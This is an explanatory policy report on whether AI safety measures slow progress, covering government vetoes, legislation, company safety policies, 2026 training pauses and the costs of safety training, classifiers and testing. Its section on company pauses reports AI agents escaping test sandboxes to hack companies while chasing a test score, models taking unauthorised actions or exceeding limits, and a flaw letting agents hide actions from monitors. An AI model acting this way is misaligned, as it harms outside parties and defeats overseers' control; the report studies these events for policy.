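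In his veto message, Newsom warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He gave more space to another objection, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

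In September 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the disclosure law, and said that California could protect its communities while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". Like the bill he vetoed in 2024, the law covers only the largest models, and it places its heaviest duties on the largest developers. He had criticised the earlier bill for that narrow coverage, but his signing of this one suggests that the coverage was not the deciding reason for the veto.

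The new law places a lighter burden on developers than the vetoed bill would have. It doesn't require them to build in a complete shutdown or hire auditors every year. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended greater transparency, which made it politically easier for him to sign. The belief that safety measures delay progress could explain why he insisted on a lighter bill, but so could pressure from companies that feared lawsuits more than lost time. Either way, the state ended up with a redesigned law rather than none.

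In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI service display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. She objected that the bill would also cover artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and that it might violate the right to free speech, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She did not argue that it would delay AI progress. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds.

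ChatGPT already shows such a notice, so it would have been hard to argue that the bill would slow AI down, but the industry still got the veto it wanted. The delay belief may therefore play no part when a safety measure fails after heavy lobbying. Hochul has also been willing to accept some delay. Earlier in 2026 she imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres, including those that AI companies use. In late November she had yet to decide on a stricter moratorium, which the legislature has passed and technology companies oppose.

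### The refusals of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei and the heads of several rival companies called for slower development and more government oversight. Trump refused within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He also denied that there was much danger, calling the companies' concerns "a hoax". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him dismissing the warnings as talk of "things that won't happen".

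Denying the danger would be enough by itself to justify Trump's refusal. Someone who thinks there is no risk will reject a safety measure that causes a single day's delay, and probably one that causes none. Trump also said that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", which is a worry about money more than time. Even if he sincerely believed that safety measures cause delay, and someone showed him one that didn't, he would still have had two other reasons to refuse.

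That June, his administration had itself banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar reports that it had to use export control law because no law specific to AI safety existed. So officials seem to accept a delay when they see a specific danger and can decide for themselves how long the delay lasts.

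David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies by hindering newer rivals. He didn't mind if the companies chose to slow down, and wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, "I support your decision to be responsible". Sacks was defending competition and opposing compulsion, which doesn't require believing that every slowdown is harmful. Amodei, however, had argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

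Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium and agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow down without Congress. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand. As a first step, he wanted a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards.

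Johnson's main stated reason for waiting was that Congress didn't know enough. In a 2021 survey by Jacobson and colleagues, a minority of state legislators gave the same reason. Evidence that a rule causes no delay would not change the mind of someone who holds that view, though evidence that it works might.

Later in September the White House reached a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Like the June order on testing models before release, it imposed no legal duty on them. A voluntary measure takes as much time as a compulsory one if companies carry it out properly, so Trump's willingness to accept voluntary measures suggests that he objects to compulsion at least as much as to delay.

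### The midterms and the FRONTIER Act

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

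The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many people voted for safety rules. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer. But a few candidates campaigned for delay. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". He expected a safety measure to cause delay and saw that delay as a reason to support it. The winner, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

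Any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" and reject legislation led by Democrats (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). An override takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, the Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. If Trump vetoes an AI bill in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether he was worried about delaying AI progress, because he had already promised to veto Democratic bills on any subject.

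In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The best-known attempt at a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to manage their risks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

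Obernolte sponsored a bill to set national rules for advanced AI, though he takes seriously the possibility that regulation could delay progress. He says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that regulation has to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". He focused oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models so that it would not delay smaller companies.

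Trahan gave several reasons why the bill had not reached a vote by September, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Few lawmakers shared her urgency, and some wanted to leave a technically complicated subject until after the election. Others were reluctant to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Companies lobbied hard, and members squabbled over details while the text went through several revisions. The belief that safety measures delay AI progress may have influenced the members who followed Trump, but they may also simply have been loyal to him or afraid of him. The other reasons she gave are ordinary ones for a bill to stall.

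Preemption of state AI laws has been one of the main disputes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers an earlier draft, from June, by the same two sponsors. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. Fiefia, who signed it, still opposed the idea in December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. He saw the speed of AI as a reason to leave states free to respond, whereas opponents of regulation often cite it as a reason not to interfere.

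The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different clause, which she calls "floor preemption". It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, but keep stricter ones.

The choice between these clauses matters to companies that complain about 50 sets of rules. The July text would give developers a single national standard in those three areas, while a floor would still let each state add duties. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December for the importance of "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If Congress did, states would have less reason to go further. Companies might then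 get much of the uniformity they want under a strict law, and any that still objected would be objecting to its strictness.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

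At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union postponed rules it had already passed. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

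European officials openly feared falling behind the United States and China. In February 2025 President Macron of France said that if those two countries had all the leading AI companies, Europe might have the best rules in the world but "we won't be regulating anything". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised at the Paris summit that month to cut red tape.

There were also practical reasons for the postponement. The technical standards for complying with the act were late, which was a reason to wait even for people who thought the duties would not slow AI progress. The Commission also lacked enforcement staff. According to The Indian Express, it had only about 40 people in an AI safety unit, and it did not appoint the act's 60-member scientific panel until June 2026. Fear of losing competitiveness probably made the postponement longer and easier to agree on,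 but some postponement was likely even without it.

The new dates apply to particular uses of AI. Duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the Omnibus left most of them in place. The officials therefore gave relief mainly to businesses that adopt AI or sell it for high-risk uses. If their main concern had been slower frontier research, suspending the duties on general-purpose models would have been a more obvious choice.

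Von der Leyen and her senior officials discussed stricter rules at a meeting outside Brussels on 4 September 2026 but reached no final conclusion. They were unsure whether tougher regulation would cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not do the same. An official with this worry might well support a measure that the United States and China also adopted, since nobody would then gain an advantage from the delay. In a speech 12 days later, von der Leyen described safety as a condition of progress, saying that without addressing the risks, "we will never be able to unlock AI's potential".

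Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Its government has not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A minister could fear losing investment without thinking that the bill would slow AI progress worldwide. Darren Jones, who worked on technology policy under the former prime minister Keir Starmer, blames the pace of government, telling The New York Times that governments think in "time scales of years, not weeks or months".

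Many countries are waiting for the United States and China to act first, and Canada came close to saying so. Its bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI. That June, its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that the United States and China had no desire to accept constraints. The belief that safety measures delay AI progress probably contributed to the decision not to revive the bill. But Canada could have waited even without this belief, because foreign companies build most frontier models and a Canadian law would have limited power over them.

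## How have AI companies acted on it?

Companies, like governments, worry about slowing down while their rivals carry on. In February 2026, this worry led Anthropic to drop a pledge to pause its work if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Yet that summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily paused some of their training.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk in September 2023. In the last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards required depended on capability thresholds. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse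 and theft.

If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that wasn't possible either, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it had the required security.

However, a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version had allowed such a reduction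 only in an "extreme emergency".

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Stronger protection, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

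Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- **All its competitors at that level have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

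A close race in which only some companies are careful fits neither description. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others kept going, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

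Anthropic's objection to a pause differed from the usual delay argument. It feared that a pause would slow its own work but barely slow AI progress overall, so the company would bear the delay without removing much risk. That objection doesn't apply to a rule that binds every frontier developer, so Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed a bill of its own.

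Some of the company's reasons had less to do with rivals. In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it adopted ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost, but that the next levels might be impossible for one company to adopt. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, a pause to wait for such security could have lasted years.

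The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a costly pause.

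Unclear thresholds are a weak reason to give up the pause, since the better response is to rewrite them. If Anthropic had expected its rivals to stop too, it could have kept the pledge and improved the tests. Fear of falling behind was therefore probably the deciding factor, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* presents it the same way.

How much protection the change removed is less clear. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the footnote had always made the promise conditional and that the company did not lower any safeguard it was using. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise that the company would break under pressure. But a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. Reporting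 that the risk is unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### The call to slow down together

A company that can't safely slow down alone could try to get everyone to slow down at once. That was the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories wanted the government's help to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The letter, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), refers to "technical and governance tools" and to the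 pace of "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build more AI.

A person could sign this letter while thinking that AI was developing at the right speed for now. OpenAI endorsed it as a company on roughly those terms, saying that "at some point in the future" development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The statement appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi.

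Altman went a little further after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked other companies in July. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for what the new models can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration. In this kind of prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

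In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

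Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take only one step alone, and it can be taken with hardly any delay because evaluators can work while training continues. The steps that would slow development depend on rivals or governments. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in February, when Semafor reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

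Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns as an example of caution, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Sacks similarly told the companies to slow down if their own models frightened them.

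All of these people accept that pacing slows AI progress. Amodei wants the extra time for safety research. Zuckerberg and Sacks would let a company delay its own model, but they don't want the delay to extend to companies that see no need for it. Evidence about how many months of delay pacing would cause wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what the time is worth and who should decide.

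In its February policy, Anthropic says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which is some evidence against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. But a slowdown could help the leading companies even if small ones were exempt, because a company near the top has less to lose from a pause than one trying to catch up. Sacks's suspicion is therefore reasonable even if Amodei is sincere.

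### What the companies paused

OpenAI had slowed down on its own before Amodei published his essay. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. Axios reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) later put the number of victims at five.

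A second trigger was early tests suggesting that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly. It also halted, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

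OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began after the company disclosed the breach, it lasted at most 38 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI says that these measures delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, but it doesn't say by how long. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the timing of the release had already been unclear, so outsiders have no original date to compare with the actual one. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

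Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents that the company reported in late July, in one of which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders. Only six months earlier, it had given up its general pledge to pause. A company's willingness to stop for a few weeks after an incident may therefore be weak evidence of whether it would accept an open-ended pause.

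OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it halted both the reinforcement learning of its frontier models and their use inside the company. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

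During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws before resuming training and found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while evading its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, so the delay also produced repairs that protect people outside the company.

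OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks before that report, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for respecting such limits far more often than its predecessor did. Shelving the newer model delayed a product that OpenAI had already built, so any effect on AI progress would be indirect.

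### How much progress did the pauses cost?

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, allows a rough estimate. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and a later update with data to 1 September 2026 gives 14.

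At that pace, a complete two-week stop would reduce the gain by 0.54 to 0.58 points. The 11 days in September would reduce it by a little over 0.4 points, and 38 days by about 1.5. By comparison, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in 13 months.

These figures show how far the best score usually moves in a period as long as each pause. They don't set an upper or lower limit on how much progress was lost. The loss could be smaller, because none of the pauses stopped all work. In August, OpenAI's researchers continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and what they learned may have made the later large run more productive.

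The loss could also be larger. Researchers who needed the results of a delayed run had to wait, and engineers who might have been improving models were rebuilding security instead. Many research jobs stayed on hold after the official two weeks, until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems. The company says meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure for the delay, and it had some reason to stress its sacrifice after an embarrassing breach.

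There is also no way to observe how OpenAI would have done without the pauses, and Anthropic is a poor comparison because it paused some of its own training that summer. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, in which case each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

The index might not show a delay, because it tracks the best model from any company, and a rival's release can keep it rising while OpenAI waits. Astra's September score was in line with the earlier trend, but much of the work on the model probably came before July. Any progress lost over the summer would show up in later models, where it would be hard to separate from other influences.

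### Would earlier precautions have saved time?

People who favour safety measures can reply that safety failures caused most of these delays. OpenAI's account gives this some support. It believes the safeguards it was already using for its public products would have prevented the July hack, but it wasn't using them in the test where the hack occurred. It also hadn't applied its monitoring to every research run in which models used tools. If OpenAI is right, using its existing safeguards in the test would have prevented the hack and much of the stoppage that followed.

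Whether the precautions would have saved time overall depends on how much they would have slowed the company. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, or just under 7 percent of a year. If the pauses had stopped all progress, a precaution that was certain to prevent both would have saved time as long as it slowed the company by less than 7 percent over the year. For a precaution with only an even chance of preventing them, the limit would be about 3.5 percent. The real limits are lower, since much of the work continued during the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing used to run the models it watches, but this isn't a 20 percent slowdown, because running models is only part of what the company does.

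OpenAI lost two weeks because it chose to stop after the hack, not because the hack itself interrupted training. A company willing to risk a second break-in could have kept going. But a company that expects to stop after a serious incident, whether out of conscience or because customers and officials would demand it, has to count the lost time among the incident's consequences.

It is less clear that earlier precautions would have prevented the September pause. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its systems in August, and a model still found a configuration error to exploit. Some of the weaknesses discovered afterwards would have been hard to find in advance. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause of its flaw in February without knowing it was a security problem, and didn't release a new version at the time.

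Outside reviewers did find other weaknesses earlier in 2026. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this.

Part of the August delay would probably have happened without any incident, because Astra's hacking ability called for stronger protection under OpenAI's own framework, and that protection takes time to build. OpenAI could still have started building it sooner and let more of the training continue meanwhile. The case that precautions would have saved time is therefore strongest for the stoppage after the July hack, because OpenAI already had safeguards that it thinks would have prevented the hack.

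## What do safety measures cost developers in time, money and performance?

The pauses of 2026 were unusual, and safety measures normally burden developers in smaller ways. Safety training can lower a model's scores, safeguards use computing power, outside tests can delay a release, and laws create paperwork. Researchers and companies have measured the lower scores and extra computing fairly carefully. Estimates of the cost of complying with laws are the largest and the least reliable.

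### Lower scores

The alignment tax is the loss of performance, or the extra cost, that comes from making a model behave safely. Researchers often call the loss of performance a "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can weaken the model's other skills because it changes weights that those skills also depend on. The risk is probably greater when the safety examples are all alike. If they are all short refusals, for example, the training does nothing to maintain the model's ability to produce long chains of reasoning.

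In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank GPT-3's answers, then trained the model to produce the kind of answers they ranked highly. The new model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most, but not all, of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

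The same training made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took about 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. Test scores don't measure this benefit, but not all of it can be attributed to safety, because OpenAI was training the model to be helpful and truthful as well as harmless.

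Losses were larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, all built on the same 32-billion-weight base, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one set of examples, every response was a fixed short thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the response included lengthy reasoning first. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions the models gave harmful answers to.

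| Model | Safety training | GPQA score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek32B | Short refusals | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | Long reasoning | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO32B | Short refusals | 34.9% | 1.2% |
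| LIMO32B | Long reasoning | 41.4% | 30.5% |

The base model scored 40.4 percent on GPQA before reasoning training, so safety training on short refusals erased everything the three models had gained. Training on long reasoning examples did less damage, but the amount varied. DeepSeek32B kept 14 of the 15 points it had gained over the base model but became only slightly safer. The s1.1-32B model kept 11 of 18, and LIMO32B kept only 1 of 9 and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the long examples, which therefore resembled its own reasoning.

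These losses are probably far larger than a commercial developer would accept. The safety training lasted 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included no mathematics or science problems to help the models retain those skills. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. They also note that the researchers who created the long examples had reported higher scores on some tests after using them, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' own results.

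In the same experiment, teaching the base model to reason made it less safe, raising the share of harmful questions to which it gave harmful answers from 16.7 percent to between 29.5 and 60.4 percent. Part of the apparent burden of safety measures therefore comes from repairing damage done by earlier training.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the tax. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), one comparison of remedies favoured model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, though a slight loss in performance remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter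 reasoning can give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, which is hard to reconcile with how much damage the short refusals did. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to preserve general ability by selecting examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for responses whose quality can be verified.

How much a safety measure lowers a model's performance therefore depends heavily on the method. A crude method could erase a year's improvement on a test, while a careful one might lower the score by a point or not at all.

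### Extra computing and wrong refusals

A developer can put a filter around a model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that check what users ask Claude, the company's main model, and what Claude writes back, and block exchanges that look dangerous. They mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers require extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

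*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the second version adds about 1 percent to the computing and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, in a month of real use. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its model, the first version would add $23.7 million to the bill and the second about $1 million.

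Anthropic made the saving by checking most conversations with almost no extra computing. It reads internal signals that Claude produces while working on a request, and these are enough to clear nearly all traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Running a classifier of that kind on everything would have added 50 percent to the computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new version, reports a 40-fold reduction from that design, which is consistent with the figure of about 1 percent.

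Anthropic measured its own product, and it has an interest in showing that safety measures add little overhead. The two figures for the new version also come from different models: the refusal figure is from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the computing figure is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0. Still, the company published the unflattering 23.7 percent figure before it had a better result. Developers run several safeguards at once, and some need more computing. OpenAI's monitoring of agents, for example, uses about 20 percent as much computing as the agents themselves.

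An official who relied on the 2025 figure would have overestimated the 2026 cost by a factor of more than 20. The cost fell after Anthropic began using the expensive version, which gave its engineers a reason to make it cheaper. A rule requiring such filters might have the same effect on other companies if it left them free to choose the design.

### How long testing takes

Outside testers now get between a few days and about four weeks with a new model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the source of this range. Miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. Many companies don't disclose how long tests last, so these figures may not be typical.

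| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
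| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while people testing o3 had days. METR had three weeks with o3, which suggests that some testers had more time.

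TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that the claim came from eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others at outside organisations. It attributes the cut in testing time to competition, including from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek that give their models away. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that the company had struck "a good balance". Testers have better tools than they did in 2023, so they can probably find more in a week now. But some of GPT-4's worrying abilities were discovered only after two months, and a one-week test would miss abilities that take that long to find.

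Time spent on safety testing does not necessarily delay a release. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI could keep preparing the product during the tests, so they may not have postponed it.

Outside evaluators say they need more time than they usually get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for giving them at least 20 business days in most cases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that within three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests for a new model or repeat tests that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,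 declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

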